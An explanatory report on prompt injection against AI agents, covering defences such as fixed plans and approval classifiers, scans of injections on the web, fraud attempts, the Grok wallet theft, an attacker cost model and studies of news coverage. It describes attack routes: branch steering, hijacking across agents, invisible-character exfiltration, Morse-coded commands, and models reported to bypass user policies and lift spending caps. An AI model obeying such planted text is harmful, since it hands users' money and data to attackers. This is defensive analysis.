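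The checks block legitimate work because people often want an agent to act on outside information. A user may ask it to pay a bill saved in a file, while the policy forbids payments based on untrusted data. Garby and colleagues built their own agent, Randori, whose planner can mark a particular piece of outside data as trusted in advance. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of the 48 tasks, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to pay whatever bill was in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking the source of data can't help there, because the real bill and the false one come from the same file.

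The fixed plan also makes the agent less capable. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL without policies on 112 industrial-maintenance tasks. The share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds a file missing can look somewhere else, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already covers that case.

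According to *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy along the way. Debugging software can require such changes, because no one can know at the start which files will matter. Xiang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, want agents to be able to replan. A second model would judge each proposed change from a few structured facts, without reading the untrusted text. An attacker could still try to fool that model, but would have far fewer ways to do it.

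Agents that operate a computer through its screen are even harder to plan for. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner write out in advance how to handle pop-ups, failed clicks and unexpected pages. The planner's programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. With this approach, the strongest models kept at most 57% of their usual performance.

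### What remains possible in the inbox

The email assistant from the start of the report, which forwards operational messages to the chief of staff, suits a fixed plan fairly well. The planner might write something like this:

```
for each message in today's inbox:
    if reader(message, "Is this about operations?") is yes:
        forward message to chief_of_staff
```

A hostile email can't add a line to this program, so it can't make the assistant send anything to an outside address. It can make the reader answer yes, which gets a false message forwarded to the chief of staff, but an ordinary email that looked operational would work just as well.

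The table shows how the main designs deal with three harms, assuming that the email software doesn't load links or images that the model writes. (Loading them could send private data out.)

| Design | Sending the inbox to a stranger | Tampering with an email the user asked for | A misleading summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant can read but not send | Blocked | Blocked | Possible |
| Fixed plan | Blocked | Possible | Possible |
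| Fixed plan, tags and policies | Blocked | Leaks to unauthorised readers blocked, false statements possible | Possible |
| User approves every email | Blocked if the user notices | Blocked if the user notices | Possible |

Tampering is most dangerous when the user asks the assistant to reply to the attacker's own message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a hidden instruction that makes the assistant encode private information in the reply using invisible characters, so even a careful user could approve the email.

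None of the designs prevents a misleading summary, because the summary has to depend on what the emails say. But a map-reduce design can limit the damage. A separate copy of the model summarises each message and ordinary software lists the results, so a hostile email can distort only its own entry. It couldn't hide another message, such as the one about a contract deadline that was hidden in Gray Swan's contest.

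### Gaps in the guarantees

Agents that are each secure can be insecure together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, planted an instruction in its database of job applicants, and asked it to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack, a workplace chat service. The coordinating agent never let its planner read the database, but it included the summary in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction and wrote a new plan that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

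The researchers fixed this by making agents pass data separately from instructions. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix. However, the attacks were static, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL.

An attacker can also exploit a legitimate branch of a plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Their planner included a branch for cookie notices because so many websites have them. They put a fake notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it and ended up on the attacker's site. The attack didn't change the plan, and a policy on clicking would have been hard to write because the effect of a click depends on what is clicked.

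The tracking software can have flaws too. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL tags a variable as secret only when the program changes it. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays the same and gets no tag, though it now reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also restarts failed programs outside the part that tracks data, and each failure can leak a little more. Attackers don't write the programs, so these flaws weaken CaMeL's guarantee more than they make attacks easy.

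A loose copy of the design may not help at all. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified CaMeL-style control and a simplified version of Progent, another privilege system, on agents that type commands into a computer. Neither clearly reduced the success of attacks, though the researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptations.

### Approval by habit

Most of these designs ask the user when the rules can't settle a question, and many products ask before nearly every action. In the code editor Visual Studio Code, GitHub's Copilot can read files by itself but needs approval for other actions. Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that this makes the usual comparisons between restricted and unrestricted agents unfair. Researchers count the tasks a restricted agent completes with no approvals, but they count an unrestricted agent's tasks as if someone had approved everything.

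They propose counting the approvals as well. On AgentDojo, basic data tracking reduced the number needed by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the share of tasks completed. Their own agent, Prudentia, can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user answers one question instead of ten. The reliability of that answer depends on how well the user checks the email, which may contain text the user can't see.

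Asking users for permission less often matters because people stop reading the requests, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users of its coding tool approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone is weak evidence that users have stopped reading, since most requests are probably harmless and a careful reader would approve them too.

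The developer site Hyrax describes a test that provides better evidence. People reviewed commands, some of them dangerous, and stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous ones (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they may pay more attention to one large decision than to many small ones.

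Anthropic responded in August 2026 by making auto mode the default for most subscribers, though large companies still have to switch it on. Auto mode replaces most of the questions with a classifier that reviews the agent's actions. The classifier stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the people did, and did not get worse as sessions went on. But the classifier is also a model that an attacker can try to fool, and the test used a fixed set of commands, so it did not measure how well the classifier resists attackers who adapt.

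OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises security teams to check whom an agent is acting for and keep its tasks within permitted limits, because a valid login doesn't show which actions someone has authorised. One such limit is a sandbox, which cuts the agent's tools off from the rest of the computer and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but says they take a lot of maintenance, because someone has to configure each new thing the agent is allowed to do.

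## What attackers do outside the laboratory

Nearly all the attacks described so far came from researchers, contestants or companies testing their own products. Evidence from outside the laboratory falls into three grades, which news reports often fail to distinguish. In a demonstration, a researcher makes a real product misbehave without harming anyone. In an attempt, somebody plants an attack where strangers' AI systems may come across it, whether or not it works. A confirmed loss requires evidence that an attack worked and that somebody lost money, data or control of a system as a result. By December 2026, there had been many demonstrations and thousands of mostly crude attempts, but few well-documented losses.

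### Searching the web for planted instructions

Attempted attacks are easiest to find on the public web, because anyone can download large parts of it. For *AI threats in the wild*, published in April 2026, Google looked for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. A simple search for injection phrases mostly turns up articles about prompt injection, so Google filtered the pages in three stages. A program first picked out pages containing well-known phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Google's model Gemini then judged the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people checked the results.

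Much of what Google found was fairly harmless. Some site owners hid jokes, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone, and others asked assistants to add useful context to summaries. Businesses told assistants to recommend them over competitors. Some sites tried to keep AI agents away, one by luring them to a page that never finishes loading.

Google classed two kinds of injection as malicious. A small number tried to steal data, and some tried to make an assistant delete all the files on its user's computer. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. Most of the attackers seemed to be individuals running experiments or playing pranks, and few had copied the more advanced data-stealing techniques that researchers published in 2025.

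The malicious category grew by 32% between the November 2025 and February 2026 snapshots. Google gave no counts, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It also didn't say whether it had adjusted for the size of the snapshots, and a snapshot of three billion pages is 50% larger than one of two billion. The rise suggests growing interest among attackers, but it is too uncertain to extrapolate from.

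Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) published counts the same month in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases. They also ran targeted searches on Censys and Shodan, which catalogue internet-connected servers. Two reviewers checked the matches and confirmed about half of them, 15,387, as injections. Common Crawl supplied 12,075 of these, on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. The pages were on only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the sample.

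Site operators placed about 81% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. The table shows the apparent purpose of all 15,387 injections, some of which had more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 |
| Override the model's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
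| Promote a product, source, website or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive. But the main targets across the whole collection were programs that gather web pages in bulk, so many of these site owners were probably trying to spoil their text for companies that copy it. The 13 attempts to steal data most resemble the email-assistant attack that worries security researchers.

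About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors, but that doesn't necessarily make them malicious. Just over half were in the headers that a server sends along with a page, which is a natural place for a note to machines. Even Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, begins its report on web injections by asking AI agents to treat the article as educational and not to obey the examples in it.

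#### Whether models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues then took 100 different injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs. The models obeyed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

Models obeyed the injected instructions 3.9% of the time when a program had reduced the page to plain text, 1.1% when they received the page's HTML code, and 0.2% when they received the server's full response. The HTML can reveal that a passage is hidden. Small models reading plain text obeyed most often, at 8%. The HTML and full-response versions were too long for some models, and 20% to 26% of those runs ended in errors. Leaving out the failed runs raises the two rates only to about 1.4% and 0.3%, so the errors don't explain much of the difference between formats. In six runs, a model pointed out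 the injection but still obeyed it.

These rates are low partly because the attackers made little effort. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and most were fixed text not tailored to a particular model. Contestants in organised tests, by contrast, revise their attacks until something works. The experiment also measured only whether a summary changed, not whether an agent with tools would go on to do something harmful.

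#### What the scans could not see

Both studies relied on Common Crawl and lists of known phrases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used different methods. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and everything behind a login, including private email. The phrase lists miss unfamiliar wording, and Khodayari and colleagues add that their search would also have missed most injections in other languages and any in images. A site could also show its injection only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else. Khodayari and colleagues therefore treat their count as a lower bound. The scans are good evidence of what careless or curious people leave in public, but a competent thief would have good reason to work where the scans don't reach.

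### Attempts to make money

A few attackers tried to steal money through public websites. In mid-2026, the security company Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described a site that posed as documentation for programming software. Its owner had filled the page with search terms so that it would rank highly, and used hidden text to tell visiting AI agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence with a card or cryptocurrency. Zscaler traced the site to someone with ten online code repositories, each linked to a similar site.

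Zscaler tested whether AI agents would pay a malicious website that asked for a small amount of cryptocurrency. It gave an agent a payment tool with no spending limit, in a test environment without real money, and ran it with 26 models, four of which paid. There is no evidence that the site ever took money from anyone through an agent. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the attacker's wallet had received payments, but none matched the amount the site asked for.

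The case is therefore an attempted fraud, but the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, says that Zscaler's findings involved financial losses. Zscaler may have encouraged the mistake by describing its own test results as "measurable real-world impact".

Other companies have found similar attempts. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at Forcepoint found a web page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for agents that can spend money. Forcepoint thought templates shared across several sites pointed to organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse but no proof of coordination, and people may be copying well-known phrases. Unit 42 found a scam page with hidden text meant to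 get AI systems that review advertising to approve it.

Attackers have tried email too. Trent (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* that the company Sublime Security saw a wave of fake invoices for about $88,000 on 22 October 2026. The emails went mainly to financial controllers and included forged earlier messages from the head of the recipient's own company. They also contained invisible instructions for any AI agent that read the inbox. Trent does not name any victims.

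#### Tools for sale

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that sellers on closed criminal forums now offer programs that put injections into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Prices start at about $150 a month. Calendar invitations could be particularly useful to an attacker because some calendars add them automatically, and an assistant may then summarise them before the user accepts them.

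An advertisement doesn't show that a tool works or that anybody has bought it. Proofpoint itself doubts whether an agent would process the hidden text in one of the sample PDFs as intended. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), earlier criminal products, unrestricted chatbots such as WormGPT, sold well at first, but users found them technically weak, and most serious criminals went back to ordinary commercial models.

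#### Rising detections

Check Point Research also reported that the share of prompts its security products flagged as long and malicious rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all prompts observed. The rate for short malicious prompts stayed roughly the same. Long prompts are more likely to include a web page or document, so the company considers the increase consistent with growing use of indirect injection.

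The report's landing page, Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* (2026), goes further, stating that indirect prompt injections rose fivefold, but the data don't establish this. Check Point Research notes that prompts were getting longer because agents were taking in more outside material. More long prompts could lead to more detections among them even if attackers changed nothing, and some detections may be false alarms or companies testing their own systems. Even when a filter flags a real attack, the detection shows only that someone attempted it. Check Point also sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits if customers read the figures as a surge.

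#### Influence instead of theft

Some ordinary businesses try to manipulate AI systems. Microsoft found 50 cases, from 31 companies, of hidden instructions in links labelled "Summarize with AI", according to Check Point Research. A user who clicked one of these links sent their assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were trying to skew later recommendations, and it is unclear how often they succeeded.

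There is better evidence that propaganda affects what deployed AI systems tell users. The Pravda network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 to get pro-Russian claims into AI systems. Check Point Research cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. The network poisons the material that models learn from or look up, which is different from prompt injection. The audit doesn't show how often ordinary users saw the claims.

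### Demonstrations on real products

Reddy and Gujral's 2025 paper on EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, calls it the first "zero-click" prompt injection exploit against a production system, meaning that the victim doesn't have to click on anything. The paper's title uses the word "real-world", which can make the attack sound like a crime, but EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers on a real product.

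*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) demonstrated an attack on Bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers. The attack required only a €0.02 transfer to the victim, with a prompt injection in the payment description. When the victim asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the assistant read the description and delivered a personalised phishing message inside the bank's app. A thief would still need the customer to believe the message and act on it.

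*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within about ten days in July 2026. One of the attacks poisoned an agent's memory. In another, Manifold Security targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, which starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks. Manifold found that the assistant didn't check whether the click was real, so another browser extension could fake one and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This flaw is closer to an ordinary software bug than to prompt injection, and the attacker first has to get a malicious extension into the victim's browser. All four attacks were demonstrations by researchers, however alarming they look together.

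### A confirmed loss

On 4 May 2026, somebody used an AI system to take cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The wallet was also connected to Bankrbot, a program that carries out cryptocurrency transactions on request. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack from public traces:

1. A digital membership token appears to have given the wallet wider permission to transfer funds.
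2. The attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code.
3. Grok reportedly translated it into plain English in a public reply that also tagged Bankrbot.
4. Bankrbot treated Grok's reply as a valid command and sent three billion DRB tokens out of the wallet.

The tokens were worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). TodayOnChain's *How one trader used morse code to trick Grok* adds that most of the money was reportedly returned, so the final loss may have been much smaller. The AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm involving AI, also lists the case. CryptoSlate couldn't examine the Morse message because its author had deleted it.

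Grok only translated a message, which is normally harmless. The theft was possible because somebody had let a chatbot's public posts serve as payment orders, and any stranger could influence those posts. A payment system that required separate approval would have stopped the attack even if Grok had translated every word.

Schulhoff had predicted real-world harm within a year of December 2025, and this case fits his prediction, though only on a small scale.

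### When an attack pays

Demonstrations have been common since 2025, so it may seem odd that thieves haven't made more visible use of them. Google's explanation is that attackers weigh costs against benefits. Injection used to be difficult, and a hijacked system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. The reasoning fits a simple rule. An attack pays when

*p* × *V* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that it succeeds, *V* is what a success is worth to the attacker, and *C* is the cost of the attempt.

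Published success rates cover only part of *p*. A benchmark puts the injection in front of an agent that has the necessary tools, and the test ends when the agent takes the harmful action. A thief also has to find an agent that can make payments, and has to keep the money afterwards. So

*p* = (share of agents that can pay) × (share of those that obey) × (share of payments the thief keeps).

**All the numbers in this example are invented.** Suppose an attacker spends $200 on a fake website and 2,000 agents visit it, so the cost per agent, *C*, is $0.10. Of those agents, 5% can make payments, 4% of those obey the site, and half of the resulting payments go through without being reversed. The chance that a visit produces a payment the attacker keeps, *p*, is then 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.5, or 0.1%. If each payment is worth $3, the attacker can expect to take in $0.003 per agent, or $6 in all, and lose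 $194.

Now suppose agents become more capable, so that half can make payments and users trust them with $30 purchases. Developers have also made them harder to fool, so only 1% obey instead of 4%. *p* still rises to 0.25%, because many more agents can pay. Separately, suppose automation cuts the cost of the website from $200 to $20.

| Invented scenario | *p* | *V* | *p* × *V* | *C* | Does it pay? |
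|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1% | $3 | $0.003 | $0.10 | No |
| Capable agents only | 0.25% | $30 | $0.075 | $0.10 | No |
| Cheap automation only | 0.1% | $3 | $0.003 | $0.01 | No |
| Both | 0.25% | $30 | $0.075 | $0.01 | Yes |

The two changes make the attack profitable only in combination. A long period with few thefts therefore doesn't guarantee that thefts will stay rare, since attackers may have little reason to act until the attack is profitable and a strong reason once it is.

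#### How the real terms are moving

Better training lowers *p* by making agents less likely to obey an attacker. Wider permissions raise *p*, because more agents then have something an attacker can use, and they also raise *V*. Spending limits could hold *V* down, but only if the agent can't change them, so a limit that the payment provider enforces would be safer. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports a demonstration by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten leading models bypassed their users' policies and lifted spending caps.

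Google expects *C* to fall because attackers have begun to automate their work with AI agents. Kurakin and colleagues' experiment with teams of attacking agents supports this, at least for attackers who can afford to run capable models. The largest cost may be finding an injection that works, and an attacker can spread that cost over every system that runs the same model until the developer updates that model.

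The rule also leaves out the attacker's other options. An attack may be profitable and still earn less than ordinary fraud. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have little incentive to change their methods while deceiving people works so well. Criminals can also attack AI systems without fooling a model, and those who can collect access keys have little need for prompt injection. Check Point Research describes a flaw that left about 300,000 internet-facing model servers leaking prompts and access keys. It also describes a campaign that collected AI login details from more than 30,000 accidentally exposed files.

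But a criminal who is already running a fraud can add an injection with almost no extra effort or expense. The fake invoices in October targeted financial controllers and also carried hidden text for AI agents. The fake software site was also set up to take money from human visitors. Here *C* is close to zero, so the injection is worth adding even if it rarely works. If the model is right, injection will spread first as an addition to ordinary scams. These two campaigns fit that pattern.

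Very valuable targets are another exception. A 1% chance at a wallet worth $150,000 has an expected value of $1,500, which could justify a lot of preparation. The rule can also explain why most injections on the web aren't thefts. A site owner who resents AI crawlers can add a line to a server's settings in minutes, and the chance of disrupting a crawler may be enough of a reward.

The rule assumes that attackers know *p*, *V* and *C*, which they often don't. Criminals may overlook a profitable attack for years or waste money on tools that never work. The rule also leaves out the risk of arrest, though that could be counted as part of *C*.

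### Losses that nobody reports

Many more losses could have occurred than the public record shows, and the victims may not know about some of them. A hijacked agent uses its owner's valid login, so the payment or email looks authorised in the records. The agent's final reply may not mention the action, as happened thousands of times in Gray Swan's contest. Stolen data is harder to notice than stolen money because the owner still has the original.

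Attackers can also keep each theft small. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the people behind the fake software site may have done this to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. A company is unlikely to investigate an unexplained $3 charge for a software licence.

The evidence may also disappear. In January 2026, only three months after the snapshot, Khodayari and colleagues rechecked injections in the visible part of web pages and found that about a third were gone. Whoever wrote the Morse message deleted it, and one of the calendar invitations that Proofpoint examined contained an instruction for the agent to delete the injection once it had finished. Even a company that discovers the loss may record it as something else. If an agent pays one of the fake invoices, the accounts department could reasonably call it invoice fraud and never look for hidden text.

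The Grok case was unusually easy to discover because the attacker and the chatbot communicated on a social network, and cryptocurrency transfers leave a public record. A theft from a company's private email would leave no such public evidence, and the company might prefer not to disclose it. Known cases therefore probably overrepresent cryptocurrency and public chatbots.

None of this shows that hidden losses are large. Nobody has measured what share of losses becomes public. Five known cases would suggest about 500 in total if that share were one in a hundred, but about ten if it were half. Very large losses are harder to hide from auditors, insurers and customers, so under-reporting could more easily conceal many small thefts and data leaks than a series of disasters.

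## What studies of news coverage have found

Journalists supply much of the public record of attacks on AI systems, because the monitors that list the Grok theft and the fake software site draw on news stories. If the claim that grew out of Schulhoff's interview is right, and journalists prefer to write about what AI can do and whose jobs it may take, that record could include few attacks even if attacks were common.

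Researchers have studied news coverage of AI many times, mostly to find out whether it is too enthusiastic. Fewer have measured how much of it is about particular dangers, and their categories tend not to clearly separate attacks on AI systems from crimes committed with them.

### Three American newspapers before ChatGPT

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), the most careful study of hype, examined 208 articles that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published online between 1 July 2021 and 30 June 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Every article had AI as a main subject and mentioned it in the title or first paragraph. Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables, such as whether costs or benefits predominated and whether the language was grandiose. They agreed closely in a trial on a subset of the articles (Krippendorff's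 alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was generally above 0.80).

Vicsek and colleagues call coverage hype only when very positive or grandiose claims are prominent and media attention is rising. Grandiose claims were rare in these articles, and were usually a sentence or two from someone developing the product. Complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common. Attention peaked in 2019 and then declined, but remained well above its early-2010s level. The researchers conclude that AI was not in a hype phase in these newspapers, and describe the mood as mild disillusionment.

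Benefits predominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. Most of that lead comes from the Wall Street Journal, which supplied nearly half the sample and emphasised benefits in 58% of its articles. The Washington Post emphasised costs in half of its articles and benefits in 29%, and the New York Times also leaned slightly towards costs. If each newspaper counted equally, the result would be about 42% to 40%. (Tone also depended strongly on whom the journalists quoted.)

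Of the 208 articles, 57% described AI as working well and 53% discussed its shortcomings. Only five mentioned fear of mass job losses, which surprised the researchers because that prediction had been so prominent in the 2010s.

These results don't show what news coverage is like now. The sample ends before Simon Willison named prompt injection and five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The three newspapers' AI coverage surged in 2023, which clearly met one of the two conditions for hype, rising attention. Vicsek and colleagues did not code later articles for the other condition, grandiose claims. They note that studies of coverage since ChatGPT disagree. Some found more emphasis on risks than before, while one found that positive coverage still dominated. Most of those studies looked only at headlines or parts of articles.

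### Coverage since ChatGPT

João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. The study ran from June 2020 to September 2023, which includes ChatGPT's first ten months. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found fascination with ChatGPT but also much tension and doubt. Journalists in all three newspapers tended to present AI's impact as unavoidable and its direction as uncertain, and compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. The university's account does not give the share of coverage that capabilities, jobs or security received.

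Magalhães still faults journalists. He argues that they served the interests of large technology companies by treating AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who oppose the way companies are introducing it. On this view, a newspaper can help AI companies without praising their products, and a study that looks only for grandiose language will miss this help.

Some researchers see hype in other outlets. *AI Hype Through an African Lens* (2026) examines how online news publications in Africa produce and sustain it. Its result may differ from the American one because of the outlets or because of the method. The African study looks at how journalists' language makes AI seem an economic and technological necessity. An article could do that in sober prose, and the American study would not count it as hype.

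*AI Hype in Journalism*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, treats hype as pervasive and traces it to journalism's norms and the technology industry's rhetoric. It explains how hype arises and does not count how often it appears, so it does not conflict with a finding that most articles in a particular newspaper are cautious.

*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* also measures tone, but only in headlines. Software rated 18.3% of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 as positive and 5.1% as negative, leaving about three-quarters neutral. The paper describes this ratio of more than three positive headlines to each negative one as an optimistic bias. But tone is a poor measure of hype. A neutral headline announcing that a company will spend $10 billion on data centres could still add to the excitement, while a cheerful one about a hospital's new scanner may not exaggerate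 anything.

The software also sorted the headlines into five themes:

- AI's future and social change
- healthcare and business
- education, research and governance
- stocks and investment
- market growth and forecasts

Business appears in three of the five themes, and neither jobs nor security has its own. This is only weak evidence that journalists ignored attacks on AI, because topic modelling, the technique behind the list, groups words that often occur together and can merge a small subject into a larger one. About 200 headlines, or 1% of the total, could have been about attacks on AI without showing up in five themes this broad.

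Studies published so far in 2026 cover little of that year's news. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) identifies six narratives in English and Spanish coverage from 2019 to 2024, including AI versus humans, technology as business, and surveillance, but none about attacks on AI. *Riding AI to Utopia or Dystopia?* (2026) focuses on education, healthcare, robotics and careers, not security. Among the studies that state their dates, the headline study covers the most recent news, but it ends in July 2025, before OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025 and before the theft through Grok in May 2026.

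### Which dangers get reported

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) comes closest to measuring how much space the news gives to different AI dangers. The researchers used GDELT, a database of world news, to find English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that contained any of 40 AI-related terms. The articles came from outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The researchers obtained the full text of 31,252 articles and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarise every negative effect of AI that each article reported. The model also assigned each effect to one of seven categories from MIT's AI Risk Repository, a collection of published lists of AI risks.

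GPT-4o classified 12,385 articles, about 40% of the total, as reporting negative effects. The table combines the figures for the six countries. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one article can report several kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Share of the 12,385 articles |
|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 33% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20% |
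| System failures and limitations | 19% |
| Misinformation | 19% |
| Privacy and security | 15% |
| Human-computer interaction, such as overreliance | 9% |

The top row combines lost and worsened jobs with inequality, environmental damage, weak regulation and the race between developers, so the study gives no figure for jobs alone.

The misuse category covers people using AI to do harm, through fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks or weapons. In right-leaning American outlets, it also included complaints that the government was using AI to push a left-wing agenda.

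Attacks on AI systems belong under privacy and security, along with models that leak personal data. MIT's scheme has a separate subcategory for attacks, but Allaham and colleagues report results only for the seven main categories. Attacks could also make up more than the 15%, because GPT-4o had to assign each effect to a single category. One article's complaint that anyone could easily break ChatGPT's guardrails counted as a system failure, and a jailbreak that helped a fraudster could easily have been counted as misuse.

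Privacy and security had a low share in every country, from 14% in the United States to 19% in Israel, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. Misuse was the most common category in the United Kingdom, India, Australia and Israel, while socioeconomic and environmental harm came first in the United States and South Africa.

GPT-4o's classifications agreed well with the researchers' on a sample of 300, with an average F1 score of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement). The choice of articles is a bigger weakness. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls, and nearly two-thirds of the retrieved articles that reported harm came from American outlets.

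### Counting incidents instead of articles

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, counts harmful events in the news. Its monitor takes stories from a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. As the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains, language models then classify each event as an incident if AI contributed to actual harm, a hazard if AI could plausibly have led to harm, or neither. The number of reported incidents is rising, according to *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation about the monitor.

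This doesn't mean that coverage has shifted towards AI's dangers, because AI news of every kind has grown. *AI incidents analysis and trends* describes incidents as a stable share of all AI-related events, while the OECD says on the monitor's page that they have fallen as a share of all AI news. Of about 1,000 AI-related events a day, around ten, or 1%, are incidents or hazards. (The methodology page elsewhere gives an average of 30 a day, which would make it 3%.) The OECD also changed its method in November 2024 and is still reclassifying older events, so comparisons across that date need care.

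The 1% figure does not measure the same thing as the 40% of articles in which GPT-4o found negative effects. An article about a new chatbot that mentions possible job losses in one paragraph reports a negative effect, but it describes no particular event for the OECD to count.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 clusters, one of which is cyberattacks. A typical entry on that subject, the OECD's *AI-Driven Cyber Attacks Surge Globally, Increasing Harm to Organizations* (2026), concerns criminals who use AI against ordinary organisations. The monitor also lists the theft through Grok, in which the AI system was the target, so its overall count includes attacks on AI as well as attacks that use it.

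The AI Incident Database gives somewhat clearer evidence because it uses the same MIT categories as Allaham and colleagues. Of 988 classified incidents, 283 (29%) fall under malicious actors and misuse, and 76 (8%) under privacy and security. If the classifications are right, attacks on AI make up at most 8% of the incidents, and less if any of the 76 are ordinary privacy leaks.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the same database's reports, attributes 57% of the incidents reported in 2025 to malicious actors. Over the whole period, 329 of the 426 such incidents were frauds, scams or targeted manipulation, and very few were cyberattacks. The socioeconomic category, which includes jobs, never had more than three incidents in a year, according to the initiative's timeline. Yet it was the largest category in the articles that Allaham and colleagues studied.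 Incident databases record events that have a date and somebody who was harmed, and a gradual loss of work rarely has either. These databases therefore can't show whether journalists write more about jobs than about attacks.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* acknowledges two other limits: people submit reports voluntarily, and nobody has yet systematically validated the language model's classifications.

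In its round-up for February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) reports that deepfake scams remain prominent and describes a pronounced new cluster of incidents involving AI agents. This is the best sign so far that coverage may be moving towards the systems most exposed to prompt injection. But an incident in the cluster is not necessarily an attack, because an agent can delete the wrong files without an attacker's help.

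### What "security" means in these studies

None of these studies gives a separate share for attacks on AI systems. The table shows what each one offers instead.

| Source | Capabilities | Business | Jobs | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 57% say AI works well, 53% discuss shortcomings | 29% mention economic benefits | 2% mention mass job losses | 10% mention AI as a factor in crime, war or security problems |
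| University of Manchester | No share | No share | No share | No share |
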